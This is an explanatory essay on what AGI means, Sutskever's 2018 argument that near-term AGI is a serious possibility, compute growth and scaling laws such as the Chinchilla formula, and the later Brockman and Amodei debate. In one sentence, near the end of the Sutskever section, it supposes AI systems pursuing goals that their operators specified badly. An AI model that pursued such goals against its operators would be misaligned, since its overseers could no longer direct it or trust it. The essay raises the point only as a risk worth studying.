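# Reaching general-purpose AI with human-like flexibility, and whether it could come soon

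## What general-purpose AI and human-like flexibility mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual work that people can. In November 2018 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, argued that people should take near-term AGI seriously as a possibility. His slides gave no date, but "near-term" can reasonably be read as within about ten years. Many researchers replied that human-like flexibility requires foundational advances and cannot be reached by scaling up existing methods. The debate has continued even though newer systems have replaced the ones both sides were discussing in 2018. Following it requires some knowledge of how current systems work, and some care with the words "general" and "new", which people use to mean quite different things.

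### How current systems work

A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. Each unit, or "neuron", multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by an adjustable number, adds up the results and passes a value on. These adjustable numbers are the network's weights, and they store what it has learned. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense. The network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After very many such steps, the outputs become useful.

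Nobody specifies which features the network should detect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. Deep learning means training many-layered networks in this way. Most leading models now use the transformer, a design whose "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the input most relevant to the part being processed.

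A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. This first stage, pretraining, needs no human labels, because the right answer is already in the text. *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a September 2021 report by a panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), gives the example of the words "I really enjoyed reading your", after which a model should give a high probability to "book" or "article" and a low one to "coffee" or "bicycle". Predicting text well across much of the internet requires grammar and a great many facts. Researchers dispute how much else it requires, and so how much else a model learns. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Scaling means using more compute (the amount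 of calculation), more data and more weights, while keeping the basic method the same.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to do what a user asks, so developers train it further, in large part by reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scores can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Automatic checks are easy to build for mathematics and code but much harder to build for editing a novel.

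Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example, adapted from real responses, in which a riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified that answer for every line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Earlier improvements had come mostly from larger models and larger pretraining runs, but during 2025 a growing share came from this extra compute and from training after pretraining. Some chains of thought, however, are repetitive or irrelevant and make no progress towards an answer.

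Everything a model can take into account at one time has to fit in its context window, including the user's request, any accompanying documents, and the chain of thought so far. If the window contains the rules of an invented card game, a good model may play it passably. But the model's weights normally don't change after training, so it retains nothing of the game once the window is cleared. Developers can partly remedy this by adding software that saves notes to a file and reloads them later, connecting the model to a database of recent facts, or adjusting the weights in another round of training. Models generally need such help to retain what they learn, whereas a person who learns the card game one day still knows it the next without anyone arranging this.

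### Narrow, general-purpose and flexible

AI researchers have long distinguished narrow AI, which excels at specific tasks, from general AI, which would have the adaptability of human intelligence. In 2021 the AI100 panel wrote that every leading application was still narrow. Its example was AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016. DeepMind's method was general, in that later versions relied far less on example games played by humans and on knowledge specific to Go, but the trained program could only play Go.

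LLMs have since made that contrast hard to apply. The same model can draft a letter, write code and answer a chemistry question, and such a system is usually called "general-purpose". The term refers to breadth, which is a much weaker claim than general intelligence, and a broad system can still lack flexibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, describes the abilities of these systems as "jagged": they did very well on difficult tests but failed at some basic tasks, and they struggled with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems.

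François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined flexibility more exactly in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He based the definition on generalization, which means performing well on cases that differ from those met in training, and he described several levels of it. Local generalization, or robustness, is at the low end. For example, a program that has learned from many labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs can also do so in new photographs. Broad generalization, which Chollet equated with flexibility, means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the builders could not foresee. A household robot with this ability could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019, Chollet knew of no example outside biology.

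He added that a system shows broad generalization only on tasks that are new to its developers as well as to the system. Developers who know a task in advance can build in the answer, in which case the system's success reflects their flexibility rather than its own.

Chollet also treated generality as a matter of degree, relative to some range of tasks. People have general ability across the tasks of human life, but they do poorly at shape-packing puzzles in four dimensions. They also do worse than a very crude rule of thumb at finding the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest.

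### Defining AGI by performance or by learning

OpenAI's Charter gives the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on performance and sets no condition on how a system acquires its abilities. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the wording on 10 April 2018, when the Charter was new, some months before Sutskever's talk. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still gives AGI as the company's mission but does not define it.

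A definition of this kind can be checked against actual jobs, but it leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points this out, though it uses much the same definition. It is a review from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked. It also lists related definitions. Surveys of experts often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and some researchers have turned performance across mental abilities into a numerical score.

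Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks lie from what it already knows. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

He doesn't simply measure skill because developers can produce it with enough training. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could only play a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. Great skill at a game is good evidence of general ability in a person, because people have to learn the game. The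 same inference fails for a machine that reached that skill through far more practice than any person could do.

A change of job shows how the two definitions differ. Someone who leaves a bakery for an insurance company's claims desk might know nothing about the work at first, but handle routine claims on her own within a week, after some instruction and a few dozen files. An AI system at the next desk, trained on ten million past claims, might be faster and more accurate than she is from the start. The system is ahead by the performance definition, and it would be AGI if it did as well in most other jobs, however much data it had needed. But her week is the more impressive achievement by the learning definition. She needed far fewer files, though she arrived with years of reading, arithmetic and dealing with annoyed customers, which is why Chollet insists on counting prior knowledge along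 with practice.

Now the company starts to insure delivery drones, for which no past claims exist. She asks a colleague, reads the policy twice and manages. If a large part of valuable work is like this, a system cannot outperform people at most of it without also being a good learner, and the two definitions cover mostly the same systems. If instead developers can collect data for each new kind of work about as fast as it appears, a poor learner could meet OpenAI's definition while falling far short of Chollet's. Some definitions require both high performance and the ability to learn. One that Sarma and colleagues list requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills.

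Neither definition is generally accepted. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Chollet offered his definition as something researchers could measure against, not as the one true definition. He built a set of puzzles called ARC to make that measurement.

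### What counts as a new method

"AGI needs something new" can be nearly trivial or very strong, depending on the size of the change the speaker has in mind.

The smallest change is to use more compute with the same design and training method. A slightly larger change is to improve the training recipe by cleaning the data more carefully, finding new tasks for reinforcement learning, or using distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do all of this.

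A new architecture or a new learning rule is a bigger step. The transformer was such an architecture. A new learning rule might let a network keep adjusting its weights while in use without catastrophic interference, the AI100 panel's term for what happens when training on a new task wipes out skills the network already had. A departure from deep learning would be more radical still. The panel described one candidate, probabilistic program induction, in which a system represents a concept by writing a small computer program for it. In 2021, most such methods were themselves narrow and needed a lot of human engineering.

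A "foundational advance" can reasonably mean a change in how systems learn or represent things that is as important as deep learning or the transformer. By that standard, more compute and better training recipes do not qualify. A new architecture or learning rule might, if its effects are large enough, and a successful replacement for deep learning certainly would. Critics of current models do not necessarily want to abandon deep learning. Chollet, for example, harshly criticized the deep learning of 2019 but allowed that methods derived from it might one day generalize much better.

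Reasoning systems are hard to classify, but it seems more accurate to call them a large improvement within existing methods than a new method. They combine the transformer and reinforcement learning, which were both already in use, and use more compute to produce an answer. Still, their abilities in mathematics and code went well beyond those of earlier models, and some readers may count them as a new method for that reason. Those readers could argue that scaling alone fell short, and would judge the history since 2018 differently while agreeing on what happened.

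### Continued improvement and sufficiency

Whether scaling will keep improving models is a separate question from whether those improvements would ever amount to general intelligence, though people often conflate the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes them. It expects sustained investment to bring continued progress through 2030, but considers it uncertain whether that progress will remove models' current shortcomings.

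An example of Chollet's shows that the answer to the first question can be "yes" while the answer to the second is "no". Suppose a video game program stores every situation it has met together with a good move. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough data, this program can reach any level of play, but its ability to generalize never changes, because that depends entirely on its fixed rule for judging similarity. Chollet thought the deep learning of 2019 was conceptually close to such a program. Even if the comparison fails for today's models, a rising score is not enough to show that the ability to handle new things is rising with it. The same goes for scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or compute. They are directly relevant to improvement, but it takes a further argument to get from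 lower prediction error to general intelligence.

That further argument also depends on the definition of AGI. A table that covered enough jobs could in principle meet OpenAI's definition, but no table of any size would meet Chollet's. Two researchers who agree about every future test score may therefore disagree about whether AGI is coming.

Scaling could also stop producing worthwhile gains, for lack of data, chips or money, only after models had become good enough to count as AGI. People who predicted a plateau and people who predicted AGI would then both be right.

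## Ilya Sutskever's 2018 case that near-term AGI is a serious possibility

Sutskever gave a keynote at the AI Frontiers Conference on 9 November 2018. He argued, in the words of one slide, that "while highly uncertain, near-term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". He said OpenAI had concluded this after reviewing six years of progress. That period began with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that he had helped build and that led much of the field to take up deep learning.

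### Progress on separate tasks

Much of Sutskever's evidence was a list of tasks on which neural networks had improved quickly. Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), a news report published four days after the talk, gives the figures. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, the error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016. In English-to-French translation, scores rose from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018 on BLEU, which measures how closely a program's wording matches human translations. Sutskever also showed realistic pictures from BigGAN, a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other.

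The last results came from games. Synced wrote that programs trained by reinforcement learning could now beat professionals at Go, Atari games and Dota 2. OpenAI itself claimed less for Dota 2 in 2018. In June, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that its system had reached a "semi-professional level". *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*, a September talk by its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman (2018), made much the same case as Sutskever's and described the company's systems as holding their own against professionals.

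Sutskever's argument rested partly on the variety of the tasks. In *Episode 85* of the podcast Voices in AI (2019), Byron Reese asked him for evidence that anyone could build AGI. Sutskever answered that researchers were using one learning algorithm for vision, speech, games and language, which suggested to him "some very deep generality". But, as with AlphaGo, the generality was in the method and not in any one trained network, so his argument works only if a method good at many tasks separately would eventually produce a single system good at all of them.

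### The 300,000-fold rise in compute

Sutskever attributed much of this progress to compute, which had grown more than 300,000-fold in the largest experiments. The number comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), which charts well-known training runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations per second for a day. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, using about 0.0055 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, needed about 1,860, the figure Ryan Carey used in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). The ratio is roughly 340,000. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, but an error of that size would barely change the trend.

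A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings. Over six years, that is one doubling every four months, or growth of about 8x a year. OpenAI's figures show slightly faster growth, with one doubling every 3.4 months, or about 10x a year, because AlphaGo Zero dates from October 2017, only about five years after AlexNet. Under Moore's Law, computing power doubles about every two years, which would have produced only a 7x increase.

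Better chips therefore explain only a small part of the rise. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Spending cannot grow tenfold a year for long. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, a company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about four years, and the US government, spending 1% of national output, would reach its limit in five or six. Carey thought much cheaper specialised hardware might extend the trend to ten years at most. Brockman had told Congress to expect the trend to continue for another five years.

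The trend ended almost immediately. According to *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a run with about 100 times the compute used for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time.

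Growth then picked up again. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a 300,000-fold increase takes just under eight years. But the 5x figure leaves out the pause. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5×10²⁶ calculations to train, roughly 3,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero. Between those two systems, growth averaged a little under 3x a year, which is still very fast by the standards of most technologies but far slower than the 2018 chart suggested.

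### The argument and its weak points

Sutskever did not set out his argument as numbered steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Since 2012, deep learning has repeatedly overcome barriers that people considered insurmountable.
2. It did so with a small set of general methods, which tend to work better with more compute.
3. The compute available to the largest experiments is growing very quickly and may go on growing.
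4. Nobody can point to a barrier that will definitely stop this progress before AGI.
5. AGI might therefore arrive soon, and people should prepare for it.

This is an inductive argument that more barriers may fall because barriers have kept falling. Sutskever knew its limits, and on a slide near the end of the talk he asked whether the trend would continue or stop, "And if so, when?" The slide included no answer. Synced wrote that he saw AI advancing at an "unstoppable pace", which makes him sound more certain than his slides do.

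Sutskever's induction depends heavily on which barriers he chose. Most of those he listed as fallen were tasks with a clear score and either plenty of examples or a game to practise on. Their fall is good evidence about similar tasks, but weaker evidence about tasks like running a small charity, where feedback is slow and nobody agrees on how to measure success. *Thoughts on short timelines*, an essay from late 2018, made a related objection. It argued that if AGI were ten years away, ground-breaking results should be arriving all the time, yet nothing since AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 seemed comparable. A program that played many games well after training on only one would have counted. Looking for transfer between tasks was sensible, but the lull after AlphaGo turned out to be a poor guide to later progress, since language models soon had much more breadth than anything in Sutskever's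 talk.

The compute figures can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised. Growth that fast was also less likely to last. In drug development, people treat rising spending with steady results as bad news, and Garfinkel wanted a clear reason to read AI differently. He was right that the chart could not establish much by itself. But he expected progress to slow soon, barring major changes, and language models instead improved even though the largest training runs stopped growing for a while.

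OpenAI's analysis also lists important results that needed little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, at an estimated 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times more. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and discovering it took little compute, although training those models later took an enormous amount. Someone who looked only at the largest experiments in 2017 would have missed it. This evidence is difficult for both sides of the dispute over scaling, because progress after 2018 depended on both a new architecture and a great deal of compute.

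Carey suggested a simple way to turn the trend into a forecast, which is to ask whether AGI is as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Anyone who thinks the remaining gap is larger should expect AGI to take more than six years. The question is crude, and the forecast depends heavily on a judgement about the size of that gap, which compute charts don't measure.

Sutskever's conclusion is so weak that none of these objections defeats it. He gave neither a date nor a probability. He asked people to think ahead about machines pursuing goals their operators specified badly, malicious people subverting AI systems, and an economy that grows out of control without improving human lives. If "near-term" means ten years, the period runs until November 2028. Even if it ends without AGI, taking the possibility seriously in 2018 could still have been right, so the outcome will be a weak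 test of the claim.

### Why a small probability could be enough

Synced's report added a remark by the philosopher Vincent Müller that if the stakes are high enough, even a 3% possibility is enough reason to do research. Müller was not responding to Sutskever. The remark comes from *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014), the introduction to a collection of conference papers, where he compared the situation to boarding a plane and learning that it had a 3% chance of crashing. A passenger would get off, even though the plane would probably land safely.

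The reasoning compares the cost of preparing with the expected loss that preparation would prevent, so it does not require the disaster to be likely. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion and has a 3% chance of happening. The expected loss is then $3 trillion, and a research programme that reduced the risk by one hundredth, from 3% to 2.97%, would be worth up to $30 billion. If the chance were 0.3%, the same proportional reduction would still be worth up to $3 billion.

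It matters what the 3% refers to, though. Sutskever was talking about the chance of AGI, while Müller, in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a reworked version of the introduction, specified the chance of "a disastrous outcome". If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 10% chance of leading to disaster if it does, the chance of disaster is only 1%. Preparation also has to do some good, and in 2014 Müller himself wondered whether rigorous work was possible on systems that people knew so little about. He worried that the field might resemble theological speculation.

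Some critics think the probabilities are too poorly founded to use at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe them as speculation that gains false authority from being expressed as numbers. They point out that governments have to prioritize and do not spend much time worrying about an alien invasion. Their objection is a strong reply to the plane comparison, because airlines have long records of flights and crashes, but there is no record of past AGIs from which to calculate the 3%.

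*Thoughts on short timelines* argues that being unable to rule out AGI within ten years does not justify giving it a 10% chance, as people sometimes do. The same reasoning would give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and the collapse of the world financial system. With twenty independent possibilities of this kind, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening within the decade would be 88%, but such events have been rarer than that in the past. The essay put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2%.

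Another objection is that the argument is a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. Such reasoning lets any large enough outcome override everything else. But *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that the comparison fails for risks of one in ten or one in a hundred. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds that people can reason fairly well about a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in ten thousand, but only confuse themselves when they try to reason about one in a billion.

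The disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can tell a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance when the event has never happened. If they can, even the sceptical estimate of 1–2% for AGI justifies some preparation, provided that AGI is fairly likely to lead to disaster and the work would help. Otherwise, there is no reliable probability to use in the calculation. The argument seems to support inexpensive research much better than costly restrictions, since a modest programme is worth funding across a much wider range of probabilities.

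### What he conceded, and what became of it

Sutskever wrote in his slides that "formidable challenges remain" and listed unsupervised learning, robust classification, reasoning and abstraction. Below them he put a row of question marks, presumably for problems nobody had identified yet.

Unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, has advanced the most. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in early 2019, and Sutskever told Reese that the approach was starting to "show signs of life". The approach became pretraining, a stage that all large language models now depend on.

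Robust classification means still recognizing things correctly when the input is unusual or when someone has altered it to fool the system. Models have improved since the image classifiers of 2018, but the underlying worry remains. In a later interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked what would explain it if language models had created little economic value by 2030. Sutskever thought this unlikely, but said the reason would be that the models were unreliable.

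Reasoning has improved greatly, especially since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Abstraction, the ability to draw a general idea from a few cases and apply it to new ones, is the hardest of the four to judge. Researchers disagree about which tests require it and which a model can pass by drawing on similar examples from training.

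### How uncertain Sutskever was

In the interview with Reese, published about five months after the talk, Sutskever claimed to know little about timing. He said that computers would become smarter than people in "some number of years", perhaps "tens of years", and later placed this in "the far future, many years or decades away". Reese mentioned that Elon Musk had predicted AGI in five years and the AI researcher Andrew Ng in five hundred. Sutskever replied that nobody could know, because nobody knew what problems they would face.

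Sutskever was much more confident that AGI was possible. He argued that the brain is made of matter, so an enormous computer that simulated all its molecules would process information just as a person does. This argument shows at most that a computer could be generally intelligent in principle. It doesn't establish whether anyone could afford such a machine, or whether neural networks are a practical shortcut to the same result.

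Sutskever expected deep learning, in some form, to last until researchers built general intelligence, unlike critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus, who regarded it as one tool among many. But he also told Reese that "important missing pieces exist" and that people had an important capability AI systems still lacked, a concern he would press much harder in 2025. His position in 2018 and 2019 was therefore compatible with general intelligence requiring a foundational advance. He thought the missing pieces might turn up soon and would probably look simple once found.

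## The view that scaling existing methods is enough

In 2018 Sutskever argued only that AGI might come soon, and he conceded that important pieces were missing. Some leaders of AI companies now go further and think that neural networks trained on large data sets, and then by reinforcement learning, will probably reach AGI with more compute, more data and routine improvements. They draw on the history of AI research and on some measurements showing that language models improve in an unusually regular way.

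### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the historical argument for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He claimed that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. With a fixed amount of computation, a researcher can improve a chess program only by adding knowledge, such as a rule about when to give up a bishop, and the rule usually helps. But within a few years far more computation is available, and a simpler program that can use all of it plays better.

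The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models in the 1970s beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

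People who believe in scaling cite this record when they argue against adding special components to today's models. Sutton said researchers should not build in simple ways of thinking about things such as space, objects and other agents. He wanted them to build in only the general methods that can discover such things.

Sutton's lesson gives weaker support to large language models in particular. Statistical models succeeded in speech recognition, but they were later replaced by deep learning, which used even more computation and even less human knowledge. Progress through greater computation can therefore include foundational advances, and the transformer could be the next method to be replaced. Sutton also wanted agents that "can discover like we can", whereas a language model is first trained on what people have already discovered.

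### Scaling laws

Sutton gave no figures for how much improvement a given amount of compute would produce. Ten months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured this for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They measured each model's average prediction error, or loss, on text it had not seen. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6.

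The loss fell along a smooth curve called a power law. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as the model had enough data, and doubling the compute multiplied it by about 0.97. The trend for compute held across eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and larger models needed fewer examples than small ones to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues also tested the models on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss on these was higher than on the training text by a roughly constant amount, so the two fell together.

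These regularities gave companies a reason to spend, because a company could train some small models, extend the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it.

Kaplan and colleagues were wrong, though, about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mistake to their reliance on early results from unfinished training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had used fewer than two.

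To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from DeepMind. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on more than four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

### The Chinchilla formula, with an example

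Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their training runs in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants chosen to fit the results.

- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. It is above zero because nobody can be sure how a sentence beginning "My sister's name is" will continue.
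- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. Even with unlimited text, a network with N parameters can only approximate the perfect predictor.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text, for a limited number of steps.

The last two terms make up the reducible error, since a larger model and more data can shrink them. The exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink.

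The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.0835 and the data term is 0.1632. Together they give a reducible error of 0.247, and adding E brings the total loss to about 1.94.

Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute, because training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by data. The size term falls to 0.0382 and the data term to 0.0856, which halves the reducible error to 0.124. But the total loss falls by only 6%, to about 1.81. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, while a perfect predictor would reach 18.5%. Halving the reducible error again would take roughly another 100-fold increase in compute.

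Later researchers re-estimated the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 data points from the colours in one of the original charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting software Hoffmann's team used had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit to Chinchilla data. The table applies all three sets of constants to the same 100-fold increase.

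| Fit | Floor (E) | Reducible error at Chinchilla's size | After 100x compute | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.247 | 0.124 | 50% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.157 | 0.069 | 44% |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 41% |

Even after the corrections, 100 times the compute removes about half of the reducible error, or slightly more. The floor is much less certain. If it is 1.91, Chinchilla had less than half as much room for improvement as the original constants implied.

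The form of the Chinchilla formula may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a modified law, which mostly fits better across several collections of training runs. In one comparison that fitted both to only part of a collection, the Chinchilla formula's error on the most distant predictions was about six times the modified law's. Such distant predictions matter most to this debate, which depends on forecasts for models far larger than any yet trained.

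### What lower prediction error says about ability

Believers in scaling argue that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. A model can't reliably complete "347 × 86 =" unless it can multiply, or predict the last line of a new proof unless it can follow the proof. Human writing contains an enormous number of such passages, so training a model just to predict text can give it many different abilities.

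This is a good argument, and Chinchilla's exam results fit it, but the loss is an average over all tokens, so it is a poor guide to any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on difficult reasoning, and the probability a model gives the right answer in those places rises from 0.1% to 90%. The model would be much better at difficult reasoning, yet its average loss would fall by only 0.0007. The 100-fold increase in the example above reduced the loss by 0.123, more than 100 times as much, and a model could achieve much of that by getting better at names, formatting and common phrases.

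A small improvement in loss can come with a large gain in ability or no noticeable gain. This is partly why people can accept the scaling laws and still disagree about their importance. Sutskever, for instance, had come to doubt by 2025 that another 100-fold increase in scale would transform models.

The laws are also most reliable for text like that used to fit them. Kaplan and colleagues found that improvement carried over to other sources, but all of those sources were human writing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range and adds that simple ones sometimes break down.

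### Brockman's claim and Amodei's argument

In April 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, claimed that the company had "definitively answered" how far text models could go. "It is going to go to AGI", he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. By "text models" he meant OpenAI's GPT series, which also handles speech and images. He was explaining why the company had given up video generation, which used a different kind of model, to concentrate on GPT.

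Brockman's evidence was weaker than his conclusion required. He cited a physics problem that a researcher had worked on for some time and that a model solved in 12 hours, and he said that OpenAI could see its way to much better models that year. Solving the problem shows considerable ability, but it does not establish that scaling existing methods is enough. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on one approach, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and said that a company has to make a bet. "Bet" seems to describe OpenAI's strategy more accurately than "definitively answered".

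Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper, gave a fuller argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that he still held a view he had written down in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute". The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter very little compared with seven things: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at larger scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable.

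Amodei's argument relies largely on the breadth of training. He recalled that the first GPT model was trained on a narrow range of literary text and did not generalize well. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. He expects skills learned through reinforcement learning to carry over to new tasks in the same way, as training expands from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

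Patel objected that companies would not need to build so many training exercises for software such as Excel or a web browser if models could learn the way people do. He added that Sutton himself is unenthusiastic about language models. Amodei conceded that there is "a genuine puzzle here", because models train on trillions of tokens and no person sees trillions of words, but he guessed that the puzzle does not matter. People start life with brains that evolution has shaped, while a network starts with random weights, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and individual learning. Once trained, a model can also learn from its context window. A window of a million tokens holds as much as a person could read in days or weeks.

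The comparison with evolution explains why a model that needs heavy training could still have general intelligence. It gives less reason to think that a trained model can learn a new job the way a person does. Amodei himself described learning within the context window as a little weaker and shorter-term than learning on the job.

Amodei's target was what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", which is more demanding than AGI in the sense of matching people in general. In a 2025 statement quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic defined it partly as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Amodei said that broad training and learning in context "may just be enough" to get there. He put the probability of getting there within ten years at 90%. He was much more confident of that than of existing methods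 being enough, partly because he expected researchers to solve continual learning soon if models turned out to need it.

His main technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. In the unfavourable case he described, models would master every task that can be scored reliably but only some of the others. He thought this was unlikely because he already saw skills carrying over from checkable tasks to other work.

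### A recipe that keeps changing

The scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann cover only pretraining, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and from using more compute for each answer.

Amodei sees this as confirmation. His 2017 list allowed for any training goal that works at scale, and he counts reinforcement learning, which DeepMind had already used for AlphaGo, as one. The gains also follow a familiar pattern, with each tenfold increase in training time adding about the same number of points to scores on mathematics contests. Amodei said that Anthropic saw this across a wide variety of tasks. But there is no public scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to the ones for pretraining, as Patel pointed out, so outsiders cannot check how far the pattern extends.

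Models without reasoning have improved less than half as fast as reasoning models on Epoch AI's index, which critics can cite as evidence that pretraining alone fell short. But this comparison probably understates what pretraining alone could have done, because companies had moved much of their effort to reasoning models. Even so, researchers had to work out how to make reinforcement learning produce useful reasoning in language models, and no scaling law predicted that this would work.

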